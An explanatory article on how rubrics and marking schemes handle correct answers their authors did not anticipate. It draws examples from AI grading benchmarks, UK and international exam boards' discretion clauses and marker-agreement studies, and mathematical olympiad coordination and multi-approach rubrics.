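# Crediting valid solutions that a rubric's authors did not anticipate

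## Why a marking scheme leaves out some correct answers

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points attached, for scoring answers to a task. Schools and universities use rubrics to mark students, and AI developers use them to score language models. *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of rubrics for language models, defines each one as a set of weighted criteria. A marking scheme is the rubric for a single examination question or olympiad problem. Hard problems often have several correct solutions, but people usually write a marking scheme from one or two of them. A correct answer that uses another method can therefore lose points.

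Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives a fair picture of what a marking scheme contains. The problem concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every divisor of a certain smaller degree has at least one coefficient equal to zero, and contestants must prove that the polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a scheme for it that offers 7 points:

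- 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case, in which the divisors have degree one less than the polynomial;
- 2 points for a counting argument: among the divisors left after removing one root at a time, two must have a zero coefficient in the same position;
- 2 points for deducing that the polynomial left after removing both of those roots has two zero coefficients side by side;
- 2 points for proving a lemma, that such a polynomial cannot have only real and distinct roots.

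A marking scheme gives points for checkpoints, which are intermediate results or steps. A contestant who completes the counting argument and stops there gets partial credit, 3 points out of 7. The scheme also lists deductions, such as a point off for a minor gap, and work that earns nothing, such as merely stating a theorem.

Most marking schemes rely on a reference solution, a worked solution that the authors use to write the rubric or that a grader compares with each answer. If only the final result counts, a reference answer is enough. This is the number, formula or phrase that an examination or a benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI models) treats as correct. The grader may be a person or an AI grader, a language model that scores answers with or without a rubric and a reference solution. *QED-Nano* (2026) includes instructions for an AI grader that describe the reference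 solution as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that an answer that does what the reference does is good enough, but a different answer may be too.

Marking schemes are usually written from reference solutions, which makes that principle hard to follow. Ma and colleagues had a language model write their schemes this way, and their experts judged about 85% of the results reasonable and of high quality. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, language models drafted rubrics from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then wrote the detailed criteria. But a single solution does not show which of its steps every correct answer needs and which are specific to its approach. This problem arose in *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics in which an AI grader compared answers with an expert's answer, and each flaw that the rubric did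 not yet cover became a new criterion. The new criteria tended to treat the expert's particular details and choices as requirements, which could penalize valid alternatives.

### The outcome space

In *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008) examined 1,913 questions and their marking schemes from the GCSE, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. They argue that a marking scheme should give credit "when, and only when" students show evidence of the abilities examiners want to see. To find where schemes fall short, they use the idea of an outcome space, the set of all actual and possible answers to a question. The term comes from a 1976 study by Marton and Säljö of how students read an academic article. Pollitt and colleagues extended it to short and tightly structured questions, and they require a scheme to let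 markers judge every likely answer in the space.

They divide the outcome space into six subsets, according to whether an answer is good or poor, whether the examiners expected it, and whether any student gave it.

| | Expected and observed | Expected only | Observed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
| Poor answers | Poor 1 | Poor 2 | Poor 3 |

The problem is Good 3, the good answers that students gave and examiners had not expected. Pollitt and colleagues want this subset to be small. An unanticipated solution is an answer that takes a route or form the rubric does not describe. It may belong to Good 3 or to Poor 3, and the grader has to work out which from the answer itself. Under-crediting is giving a Good 3 answer fewer points than it deserves, and over-crediting is giving an answer more than it deserves.

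The size of Good 3 depends partly on how much freedom the question leaves. Pollitt and colleagues place questions on a scale from very constrained, with multiple choice at the extreme, to unconstrained, typically essays. Even near the constrained end, a list of accepted answers can be too short. One question asked for a hardwood commonly used in children's toys, and its scheme accepted only beech, although the British Toy and Hobby Association recommended beech, elm and cherry in a document for GCSE students. An olympiad problem fixes the conclusion but not the method of reaching it, so its authors have far more to foresee. Foreseeing valid answers is also hard for examiners because they know what a question is supposed to mean and cannot read it as a 15-year-old would under examination conditions.

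A list will rarely cover every possible answer, so Pollitt and colleagues recommend adding a principle to it. In one question, pupils had to sketch a mechanism for tipping a hopper. They think an ideal scheme would list the most likely good and poor mechanisms and then define what counts as practical, so that markers can judge a design that is not on the list. Examination boards also use discretion clauses, which are instructions that let graders credit valid work the rubric does not list.

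### Four ways a valid answer loses marks

A valid answer can lose marks because its method skips a listed checkpoint, its result is written in a different but equivalent form, the question allows another reading, or the reference answer is wrong.

The olympiad scheme above illustrates the skipped checkpoint. Its last item gives 2 points for a complete proof of the lemma by Rolle's theorem or by Descartes' rule of signs, the two arguments in the reference solution. If a contestant proves the lemma soundly by another argument, a grader who reads that item literally gives only 5 points out of 7. A complete proof that doesn't use the lemma, or doesn't use the counting argument, may score even lower. Ma and colleagues foresaw this and told their human experts not to use the scheme as a rigid checklist. However, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found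 that an AI grader in a proof-based university course sometimes compared a student's work directly with the instructor's solution and gave a lower mark when the approach differed significantly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, wrote two rubrics for most of their calculus questions: a fixed one that checks the required steps of standard solutions, and a flexible one that allows credit for uncommon but valid approaches.

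Checkpoints matter only where graders mark the working. Where only the final answer counts, solvers may take any route, but they can still lose all the marks because of the form in which they write the result. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks in which specialists decided whether a rejected answer, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. One problem follows a diver from a ten-metre board into the water and asks, among other things, for the depth after a time *t*. The model's formula contained (*bV*₀/*m*)*t* where the reference had the equivalent *bV*₀*t*/*m*. The other parts matched just as closely, but the automatic grader gave the answer zero.

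Recognising equivalence can take more than algebra. Another question in the audit asked for the force between the ends of a polymer chain when the ends are close together. The model gave a more general law, with an extra factor that tends to 1 as the separation shrinks and a minus sign to mark attraction. The two answers agree in the limit that the question specified. Simple text matching can reject a correct answer just for its wording. The strict matcher in *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about physical scenes, rejected "2" where the reference answer was "object_2", and rejected a correct description of an elastic collision because it lacked the keyword. AI graders can make a similar mistake. Yu and colleagues saw theirs deduct points for disorganised or nonstandard presentation after recognising that the solution was valid.

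A question that can be read in two ways can have two right answers, but the reference records only one. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a model of interacting quantum spins on a lattice. It asks for the lowest energy to three decimal places but doesn't give the formula for the energy. Physicists use two common conventions for the spins, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four, so a solver who doesn't use the reference's convention will get a number that looks plainly wrong. The auditors fixed the question by adding the formula. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics, the graders left a similar ambiguity in place. "Logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" can mean derivatives with respect to *N* or to log *N*, and the graders accepted either reading if the solver stated the convention and used it consistently.

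Finally, the solver may be right and the reference wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, includes a problem about the angles between four stars as seen by two observers in different frames of reference. The reference solution's algebra was correct, but its last line contained an arithmetic mistake. The model had given the right value, 2 − √2. When a program generates the reference answers, one mistake can affect many questions. The instructions for *RuleArena Tax*, a benchmark of tax calculations, include a rule that a certain line of the form cannot fall below zero, but the program that generated the reference answers omitted it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored the rule, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

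### What the loss does to a comparison

Expert audits can measure how often graders reject valid answers. The harm to a comparison also depends on whose answers they reject. Take an invented example with two solvers, A and B, who each answer 80% of the problems correctly. Solver A uses the expected method in 90% of its correct answers, solver B in 60%. Correct answers by the expected method receive full credit, and other correct answers keep 30% of theirs. The average scores are then:

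A: 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.744

B: 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.576

The solvers are equally able, yet A leads by almost 17 percentage points. Even if Solver B solved every problem with the same mix of methods, B would score 0.72, still less than A.

In general, let *a* be the share of problems that a solver gets right, *m* the share of those correct answers that use the expected method, and *c* the share of credit that other correct answers keep. The average score is

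*S* = *a* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*]

For two equally able solvers, the difference in score is *a* × (*m*_A − *m*_B) × (1 − *c*). The difference is zero if both use the expected method equally often, or if other methods receive full credit. Under-crediting everyone equally lowers the scores but keeps their order. The order matters by the standard of *Improving Marking Quality through a Taxonomy of Mark Schemes* (2011), which holds that a marking scheme must give more marks to the pupils who are better at the subject, whereas the scheme in the invented example gives more marks to the more conventional solver.

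The formula assumes that all problems carry equal weight, that the expected method always earns full marks, and that *c* is the same for both solvers. It also assumes that every answer is either correct or worthless, which leaves out deserved partial credit, and that worthless answers earn nothing.

### Why over-crediting must count too

Graders do give points to worthless or weak answers. Pollitt and colleagues describe a 4-mark question on how glaciers wear down the land, whose scheme lists nine creditable points and accepts any four. They judge that this answer earns full marks: "Gravity makes the glacier move slowly, and over time it smoothes the surface." It doesn't give the mechanism, in which rocks in the moving ice scrape the ground. AI graders with a rubric can make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), human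 graders gave a flawed proof 2 points out of 7. An AI grader with the full marking materials gave it 7 in all 16 attempts, but without those materials it gave an average of 1.94.

To allow for such errors, the formula needs an added term, (1 − *a*) × *w*, where *w* is the average credit that wrong answers receive. For pass-or-fail grading, this gives the equation that Fiedler (2026) uses in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* for the share of answers an AI grader accepts. The two errors push the score in opposite directions, so they can offset each other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. It overstates the accuracy of any solver below 75% and understates the accuracy of any solver above it. At exactly 75%, the average score is right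 even though the grader misjudges 15% of the answers, half in each direction.

Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the bias. If *p* is the share of answers that the grader accepts, *r* the share of correct answers it rejects and *w* the share of incorrect answers it accepts, the corrected accuracy is (*p* − *w*) / (1 − *r* − *w*). Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates from a sample that humans have also graded. The correction works across solvers only if the grader's errors depend solely on whether an answer is correct, and that condition fails when unexpected methods lose credit. In the invented example, where *w* is zero, the grader gives A 93% of the credit it deserves and B 72%. Dividing each score by its own percentage gives an accuracy of 0.8 for both, but dividing B's score by A's percentage gives 0.62.

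Fiedler reports a real comparison that went wrong in this way. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One AI grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The result was reversed because the grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Nothing in the case suggests that unexpected methods caused this difference.

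Grading more generously is also a limited remedy, because it gives credit to wrong answers. Suppose the examiners in the invented example tell the grader to credit anything plausible. Unexpected correct answers now keep all their credit, but wrong answers earn half credit on average. Solvers A and B both score 0.9, so the unfairness between them is gone. However, a weaker solver who is right on only 60% of the problems now scores 0.8, which shrinks a true gap of 20 points to 10. An audit of only rejected answers can find under-crediting but not over-crediting. The audit by Ansari and colleagues has this limitation on four of its six benchmarks, where they reviewed only questions that the original grader had marked wrong.

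## Discretion clauses in public examinations

Examination boards usually print their discretion clauses at the front of a marking scheme, before the instructions for individual questions. Cambridge, which runs one board for UK schools and another for schools abroad, has used several versions. Its UK board, OCR (2021), instructed examiners marking a history paper to give alternative correct answers and unexpected approaches marks that fairly reflected the knowledge and skills shown. Cambridge International Examinations' *Mark Scheme for the October/November 2014 series* (2014), for a Spanish paper, explains that such a clause is needed because no scheme can list every acceptable alternative. Examiners had to decide whether an unexpected answer communicated the required elements, and to consult the Principal Examiner, the most senior examiner for the paper, if necessary. Under the general principles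 in Cambridge International's *English General Paper 8021/01 Component 1 Essay Mark Scheme* (2025), a specimen for examinations from 2028, examiners credit valid answers that go beyond the syllabus and the scheme, "referring to your Team Leader as appropriate". A team leader supervises a group of markers and checks samples of their work.

Mathematics schemes add a rule for awarding marks for unfamiliar methods. For GCSE Mathematics, Cambridge OCR tells examiners to give "as far as possible equivalent marks for equivalent work" when the scheme does not provide for a method. In January 2025, after feedback from teachers, the board added that this includes visual methods such as bar models and ratio tables, and that examiners in doubt should consult their team leader. It said its approach to marking had not changed. The original wording already covered a correct bar model, but this was evidently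 unclear to some teachers.

AQA, another English board, prints a "typical solution" beside the marking instructions in its *A-level Mathematics 7357/2 Paper 2 Mark scheme* (2022), but examiners must award credit by the instructions. They apply the same principles to methods that the instructions do not cover, and credit any valid method. In one question, candidates must find the largest possible area of a triangle, with a mark for justifying that the value is a maximum. They can use the second derivative, test the gradient on either side, or argue that there is only one turning point and that the area is zero at both ends of the interval.

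Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026) also has two columns. A generic scheme gives the reason for each mark, and an illustrative scheme covers the methods markers commonly see. Markers normally use the illustrative scheme and turn to the generic one only when the illustrative scheme does not cover a candidate's method.

In the International Baccalaureate, a diploma programme for schools in many countries, the May 2017 *Mathematics paper 1 TZ2 SL markscheme* required examiners who awarded a mark for work outside the scheme to label it as discretionary and write a brief note explaining the decision. In the United States, the College Board's *2002 AP Physics Scoring Guidelines* print the most common solutions and allow "appropriate credit for correct work" by other methods. The *AP Physics 2017 Scoring Guidelines* repeat this provision and sometimes add a common alternative.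 The College Board's *AP Physics C* (2025) guidelines build some of this flexibility into individual points. For example, one point is for choosing quantities that give a straight-line graph from which a student can find a coefficient of friction. The guidelines give one suitable pair, but also accept its reciprocal and other equivalent graphs.

### The path of one unexpected answer

Unfamiliar work is harder to mark when it contains a mistake than when it is complete and correct. In an earlier mechanics mark scheme, OCR reminded examiners that the scheme exists to help them mark incorrect solutions, since correct work leading to a correct answer earns full marks anyway.

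In an invented GCSE question worth 3 marks, Ana and Ben share £56 in the ratio 3 : 4, and candidates must find how much more Ben gets. The scheme gives one mark for dividing 56 by 7, one for working out both shares and subtracting, and one for the answer, £8. A candidate draws a bar of three boxes above a bar of four, writes 56 ÷ 7 = 9, shades the extra box in Ben's bar and answers £9. The drawing is equivalent to the second step, because the difference between the shares is one box. If equivalent work earns equivalent marks, the candidate gets 2 out of 3, but a marker who looks for two shares and a subtraction will give 1.

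The board has a chance to settle the matter at standardisation, where examiners learn to apply the scheme in the same way. AQA's examiners read a number of scripts beforehand, drawn from a range of schools and colleges according to AQA's *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019). They then discuss answers that the scheme does not cover and rule on them. Some boards standardise online. *Online standardisation*, a study across exam boards that included a survey of 12,681 examiners, describes a process with up to three phases. Examiners look at papers alongside a provisional scheme, practise on answers for which they can see the definitive marks, and then have to qualify. If the bar model turns up early enough, every marker receives the ruling in the amended scheme. But a rare method may not appear in any of the scripts that examiners read in advance.

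In that case, a marker has to notice during live marking that the drawing is a method. To explain a pattern in his data, Bramley (2009) speculates in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* that a marker who has got used to scanning for the most common correct answer may mark a different one wrong, even though the scheme allows it. A method that the scheme omits would presumably be even easier to miss. OCR told examiners in its mechanics scheme that a correct result after apparently incorrect working often means that the candidate used an unfamiliar method. This doesn't help with the bar model, because the candidate's slip has made the result wrong.

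A marker who notices the drawing may still not refer it. AQA requires examiners to refer unusual answers that did not come up at standardisation to the Lead Examiner, but most of the other clauses call for referral only when the examiner is in doubt. Under those clauses, a marker who is sure that the drawing deserves 1 mark will not ask anyone. Examiners also work under instructions that discourage delay and departures from the scheme. For a June 2025 paper, OCR (2025) told them to "Mark strictly to the mark scheme" and called it essential that they meet the deadlines for completing half and then all of the marking.

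If the question reaches a senior examiner, that person decides whether the method is valid and which marks it matches. The decision can be wrong or hard for other examiners to apply. AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review for Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, describes a 2011 study in which Black, Suto and Bramley watched senior markers agree on marks and then compared other examiners' marks with the agreed ones. Marking was less accurate where the senior markers' discussions had been longer and more contentious.

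The ruling must then reach the other markers, and someone must correct the scripts they have already marked. The AQA, Scottish and Cambridge International schemes tell markers to refer questions to someone more senior, but they do not set out how other markers learn of a late ruling or who reopens earlier scripts. Routine checks may not find the affected candidates. Suppose a marker has 400 scripts, two of which use the bar model, and the team leader re-marks 20 at random. The sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two.

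Candidates can ask for a review after the results come out. Cambridge International's *Enquiries about results, and marks on scripts* (2024) explains that reviewers follow the Principal Examiner's standard, as the original markers did, to be fair to candidates who do not ask for a review. A reviewer can therefore correct a marker who ignored the Principal Examiner's ruling, but will probably repeat a ruling that was too narrow.

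### When a board may refuse a valid method

Some questions test a particular method. When a question requires one, AQA's examiners must usually see evidence of it before they give any marks. Scottish candidates may use any correct method unless the question specifies or excludes one, and the IB's 2017 scheme has a similar exception.

In mathematics, the usual signal is the word "hence", which means candidates must use their previous answer. "Hence, or otherwise" means they may use another method. *Mathematics paper 1 SL markscheme*, from the IB's November 2011 examinations, allowed candidates who made an error in one part to earn marks for correct answers to later parts, "unless the question says hence". It allowed this because a different approach often does not depend on the earlier result.

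In AQA's 2022 paper, candidates show that (2 + 5*x*)⁴ − (2 − 5*x*)⁴ equals 320*x* + 2000*x*³, and then integrate. The typical solution integrates the simplified expression, but the mark scheme gives the same 2 marks for integrating the original brackets directly. A question that required candidates to use the earlier result would rule out the direct method, even though it leads to a correct integral.

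Another question in that paper gives the value *c* = −13 and asks candidates to show that it is right. A candidate who substitutes −13 and correctly checks that it works can earn at most 2 of the 4 marks. The Scottish paper gives more credit for a check. Candidates have to write 2*x*² + 20*x* + 3 in completed-square form, which is 2(*x* + 5)² − 47. The answer alone earns 2 of the 3 marks, and a candidate who also expands it as a check earns all 3. The difference is probably because the Scottish candidates had to find the answer themselves, whereas AQA's candidates were given it.

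The same reasoning applies outside mathematics. In the 2014 Spanish paper, candidates answered questions about a text in their own words. Copying more than four consecutive words from the text usually invalidated an answer, even if the information was accurate, because copying does not show that the candidate can express it in Spanish.

A refusal of this kind fits Pollitt and colleagues' principle that credit should depend on evidence of the ability the examiners want to see. It is fair only if candidates could tell from the question which ability that was. The word "Hence" makes this clear to candidates who have learned what it means. An instruction to "show" that a result is true is less clear, because a correct check also shows this in the everyday sense of the word.

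### What flexibility costs in consistency

The more answers a scheme allows, the more markers have to judge for themselves, and the more they may disagree. Bramley measured how often markers disagree, using marks from 38 live examination papers that Cambridge's two boards set in 2006 for students aged 16 to 18. For about 100 candidates per paper, Bramley compared an examiner's mark for each question with the mark the team leader gave when re-marking it. This produced more than 114,000 comparisons on about 1,000 questions.

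Bramley sorted the questions into three types. An objective question has only one accepted answer. For a points-based question, the scheme lists the points that earn credit, but markers have to find them in the answer and recognise acceptable variations. For a levels-based question, usually an essay, the scheme describes several levels of quality. The table shows how often the two markers agreed exactly on the first two types. In the last column, each additional mark carries the same risk of disagreement as a 1-mark question.

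| Marks available | Objective | Points-based | Points-based, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 89.7% | 87.3% |

The predicted agreement rate is the 1-mark rate raised to the power of the number of marks. It is close to the observed figures, so much of the fall from 96.7% to 89.7% is expected when markers make four decisions instead of one. Among questions worth the same number of marks, agreement was also lower on points-based questions than on objective ones, by about 3 percentage points at 1 mark and about 10 points at 5 to 9 marks.

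Bramley also compared questions that had more acceptable answers than marks with questions where the two numbers were equal. Agreement was about 4 points lower on 1-mark and 2-mark questions with extra answers, and the gap was wider on longer questions. This is the study's closest estimate of how much flexibility reduces agreement, but it is probably too high. Bramley describes this as a comparison among points-based questions, but the graph also includes objective questions, which by definition have a single accepted answer. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between the two question types rather than from the extra answers.

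Agreement was also about 6 points lower on questions that required two or more sentences than on those that required diagrams, formulas and the like. Bramley suggests that candidates can express the same idea in more ways in prose, which leaves markers with more to interpret.

Markers did not always agree less when the mark scheme was less constrained. Compared with points-based questions, levels-based questions had slightly lower agreement at 4 marks, the same at 5 to 9, and higher at 10 or more. Bramley advises caution because the long levels-based questions came mostly from a few subjects. Checking a long answer against many separate points also gives a marker many chances to make errors.

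Schemes that listed more variants had mixed results. On points-based questions, agreement was 2 or 3 points higher when the scheme included notes such as "also accept", except on 2-mark questions. On objective questions, agreement was slightly lower with such notes, which Bramley's idea about scanning was meant to explain. All these figures are associations. The boards did not assign schemes to questions at random, and a question with many acceptable answers may be harder to mark for other reasons.

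Markers can also agree on a wrong mark, as when the examiner and the team leader both under-credit the bar model by giving it 1 mark. The team leaders in Bramley's data could see the first mark, which may have drawn their own marks towards it. A board can also raise agreement by making a question worse. Bramley imagines a question that asks for two types of rock and accepts any two of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. Ruling out igneous would leave exactly two answers and probably make marking more consistent, but a pupil who knew only igneous and one other type would lose a mark.

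The study by Black, Suto and Bramley gives more direct evidence about unexpected answers. Its examiners marked answers without seeing the marks that senior examiners had agreed, and AlphaPlus reports that they were less accurate on atypical answers. Atypicality was one of the features of an answer most strongly associated with marking accuracy, along with crossings-out and writing outside the answer space. Child, Munro and Benton (2015), in *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features*, report that earlier work by Suto and Nádas found lower reliability on questions where examiners had to scrutinise unexpected responses.

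Child and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments on marking schemes, but it tested a scheme's presentation rather than its flexibility. Twenty examiners marked 150 GCSE English scripts, half of them with the original scheme and half with a clearer layout of the same content. Reliability did not improve significantly on one question and may have improved somewhat on the other, partly because examiners used a wider range of marks.

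### Stating the principle instead of listing the answers

If markers struggle with answers that are not on the list, a board can lengthen the list or explain its purpose. AlphaPlus's review for Ofqual reports the case for explaining its purpose. The reviewers found 115 potentially relevant articles on marking and analysed 76 in detail. The most consistent message about marking schemes was to keep them clear and avoid unnecessary complication. The review also cites Pollitt and colleagues, who advise stating the principle for awarding credit instead of trying to foresee every answer. Ofqual's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes* (2014), the regulator's page for the review, repeats this advice as the view of some authors.

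AlphaPlus connects this advice with the finding on atypical answers. Longer lists reduce the number of answers that markers must judge without guidance but, as Child and colleagues point out, they also give markers more to hold in mind.

Markers can overlook a principle in a mark scheme if the scheme contains too much detail. AlphaPlus describes schemes for national English tests at key stage 3 (ages 11 to 14) that gave markers the objective of each question, sample content, descriptions of performance and example answers. Markers relied mainly on the descriptions, sometimes checked them against the examples, and remained unsure about several key issues.

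There is still little evidence that a principle works better than a list. AlphaPlus found little detailed research on marking schemes, and neither Bramley nor Child and colleagues had one group of markers use a list and another use a principle to mark the same answers. Markers can also misapply a principle. In an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn that AlphaPlus describes, participants marked two essays, one well written but off the subject, the other relevant but full of language errors. The marking scheme emphasised relevance, but education students still preferred the well-written essay when they used it. Business and marketing students preferred the relevant essay without the scheme but rated the two about equally with it. None of the participants had been trained to use the scheme.

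A principle also has to be general enough to cover a different method. The Scottish generic scheme is supposed to give the reason for each mark, but in the question about rewriting 2*x*² + 20*x* + 3, the first mark is for identifying a common factor. A candidate who expands the target form and compares coefficients never does that, so the scheme needs a second set of reasons for that method. AQA's mark for justifying a maximum is defined by what the candidate has to establish, so an examiner can apply it to an argument that nobody on the board thought of.

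## How mathematical olympiads mark alternative solutions

A mathematical olympiad has fewer scripts to mark than an examination board, so a small group of mathematicians can settle the difficult ones together, whereas a board has to pass each ruling on an unexpected method to many markers. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. More than 100 countries each send up to six contestants, who attempt six problems over two days. Each solution receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7.

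### How the IMO agrees on a score

The IMO calls its grading process coordination. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), a chief coordinator oversees the process, and each problem has a problem captain and a group of coordinators. The chief coordinator directs the drafting of the marking schemes. The Jury, made up of a chair and the national team leaders, approves the schemes before the contest.

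In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance and has been a coordinator several times, describes how coordinators write a marking scheme. They first try to solve the problem themselves, then meet to discuss possible solutions and decide which pieces of progress deserve points. In 2024, the first draft for Chen's problem took most of a day. Chen says one of the hardest parts of writing an IMO scheme is usually that coordinators cannot see contestants' work beforehand.

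After the contest, each team's leader and deputy leader assess their own contestants' scripts, and the coordinators assess the same scripts independently. There is little time for this. In 2024, Chen's scripts arrived in the afternoon and the meetings began the next morning, so Chen read from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. Contestants write in their own languages, and leaders translate where necessary.

Two coordinators then meet the leader, usually with the deputy, to agree on the scores. Leaders argue for as many points as they honestly can, while coordinators try to treat all countries alike. This helps contestants with unusual solutions, because an examination marker may overlook an unfamiliar method, but a team leader has read the script closely and has good reason to point it out. Leaders may also help colleagues from other countries with difficult solutions.

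If the leader and the coordinators cannot agree, they take the script to the problem captain, and then to the chief coordinator. If the leader still disagrees, the chief coordinator recommends a score to the Jury, which makes the final decision. Disputes rarely go that far. Imre Leader, who briefed the coordinators in 2024, told them that nobody had had to consider taking a case to the Jury that year.

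Because the host organisation provides the coordinators, the leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed a problem coordinate the host country's scripts for that problem, with help from the problem captain.

The IMO expects leaders to obtain scores that are consistent with the marking scheme and fairly reward the quality of the work. These aims can conflict if the scheme gives no points for a promising approach. At the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), a similar contest, an appeal committee of seven leaders makes the final decision in such disputes. Under EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, the team's leader and the coordinators each present their view and suggest a score, and the leader translates the relevant parts of the solution into English. A committee member who brings an appeal steps aside for that case.

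The committee must follow the scheme that the Jury approved. The scheme can change only in special situations, and both the chair of the Jury and the chief coordinator must approve the change. By the time of an appeal, the coordinators may have agreed on many scores under the existing scheme, so changing it for one contestant could be unfair to others who made the same progress. But the rule also makes it harder to correct a scheme that undervalues a particular approach. The rule should matter less for an approach that the scheme doesn't mention at all, because the committee can then award points without contradicting the scheme.

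### A separate list for each approach

Chen also runs the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a contest in the style of the American olympiad. In *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), Chen writes that a rubric should tell graders how to score most ordinary scripts. It doesn't need to determine the score of every script, which is impossible for most problems because someone will find a completely different solution or make a mistake that nobody could have imagined. Chen advises captains not to spend time trying to predict these.

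The problem captain scores every script that the rubric does not cover. Because one person makes all these decisions, similar scripts should receive similar scores. This works only if there are few such scripts and the graders recognise them. A captain can also be consistently wrong, for example by undervaluing the same unfamiliar idea in every script. At the IMO, team leaders can challenge such a decision.

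Chen recommends a separate list of items for each broad class of approach that the captain can foresee. Graders score a script on every relevant list and normally take the highest result. They never add points from different approaches, although some items may appear on all the lists. A contestant who makes a small start in two directions therefore gets credit for the better one. Some AI graders now follow similar rules.

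The 2026 marking schemes of the IMC, a mathematics competition for university students, show how captains can keep such lists comparable. For Problem 7, which concerns the smallest possible area of a certain region, IMC (2026) has a geometric list and an integral list, each worth 10 points:

| Stage of the proof | Geometric list | Integral list |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the region contains a simpler shape | 4 points for a lemma about a trapezium or an hourglass | 1 + 2 + 1 points for working with horizontal slices |
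| Bound the area in the easier case | 1 point | 1 point |
| Bound the area in the harder case | 3 points | 3 points |
| Give an example that reaches the bound | 2 points | 2 points |

The integral list divides the first stage into smaller steps, but the total for that stage is the same. A contestant who completes the same stage by either method should get the same number of points. A variant of the geometric list gives 5 points for a stronger lemma that deals with the first two stages together.

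Sometimes one list is enough because its items describe what a contestant must establish and leave the method open. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *BMO Marking* gives an example from the 2002–3 first round. Contestants had to find four missing digits of 34!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 34. One of these, *a*, is the last digit before the final zeros. Without those zeros, the number ends in 3, 5 and *a* and must be divisible by 8, so *a* is 2. A contestant can also calculate the last digit directly, which takes longer. The scheme gives 2 points for "*a* = 2 with reasoning", and either method earns them. Short and elegant solutions receive no extra credit.

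Captains also need to state how items within a list combine. Olympiad graders usually divide scripts into those that essentially solve the problem, which earn 5 to 7 points, and those that do not, which earn 0 to 2. Simply adding the points for each item can undermine this division. For a problem with two halves, a captain may give 2 points for either half but 7 for both, which graders jokingly write as "2 + 2 = 7". If a problem has four useful first observations, each worth 1 or 2 points, a contestant who makes all four may still get only 2. Graders rarely give 3 or 4 points, and mostly do so for two-part problems or strange scripts that don't fit easily into either group.

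Chen also advises against giving points for just mentioning a theorem. A contestant should have to apply it to the problem and draw a conclusion. Otherwise, each extra list would add more theorems that contestants could name in the hope of collecting points.

### Two routes through one problem

Problem 2 of the 2021 USEMO shows how the lists work. Contestants had to find every positive integer *n* for which 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly *n* positive divisors. For example, 6 qualifies because 2⁶ − 1 = 63 has six divisors (1, 3, 7, 9, 21 and 63). The answer is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32. The rubric has separate lists for two official solutions, one using factorisation and the other using Zsigmondy's theorem, a result about the prime factors of numbers such as 2ⁿ − 1.

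The factorisation solution starts by writing *n* as 2ᵏ*m*, where *m* is odd. Then

2ⁿ − 1 = (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᵐ + 1)(2²ᵐ + 1)(2⁴ᵐ + 1)…

This product has *k* + 1 factors, and no two share a prime. The number of divisors of 2ⁿ − 1 is therefore the product of the factors' divisor counts. Only squares have an odd number of divisors, so if none of the factors were a square, the total would be divisible by 2ᵏ⁺¹. But the total has to equal *n*, which is divisible by 2ᵏ and no higher power of 2, so at least one factor is a square. Proving this earns 2 points.

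The only square of the form 2ʳ − 1 with *r* positive is 1, and the only square of the form 2ʳ + 1 is 9. So *m* is 1 or 3, which earns 3 points. If *m* is 1, then *n* is a power of 2, and every factor after the first must be prime. These factors are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, but the next one is not prime, so *n* is at most 32. If *m* is 3, only *n* = 6 works.

The other solution uses Zsigmondy's theorem, which implies that for every *d* greater than 1 except 6, 2ᵈ − 1 has a prime factor that does not divide 2ᵏ − 1 for any positive integer *k* less than *d*. If *d* divides *n*, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. Each divisor of *n* other than 1 and 6 therefore gives 2ⁿ − 1 a different prime factor.

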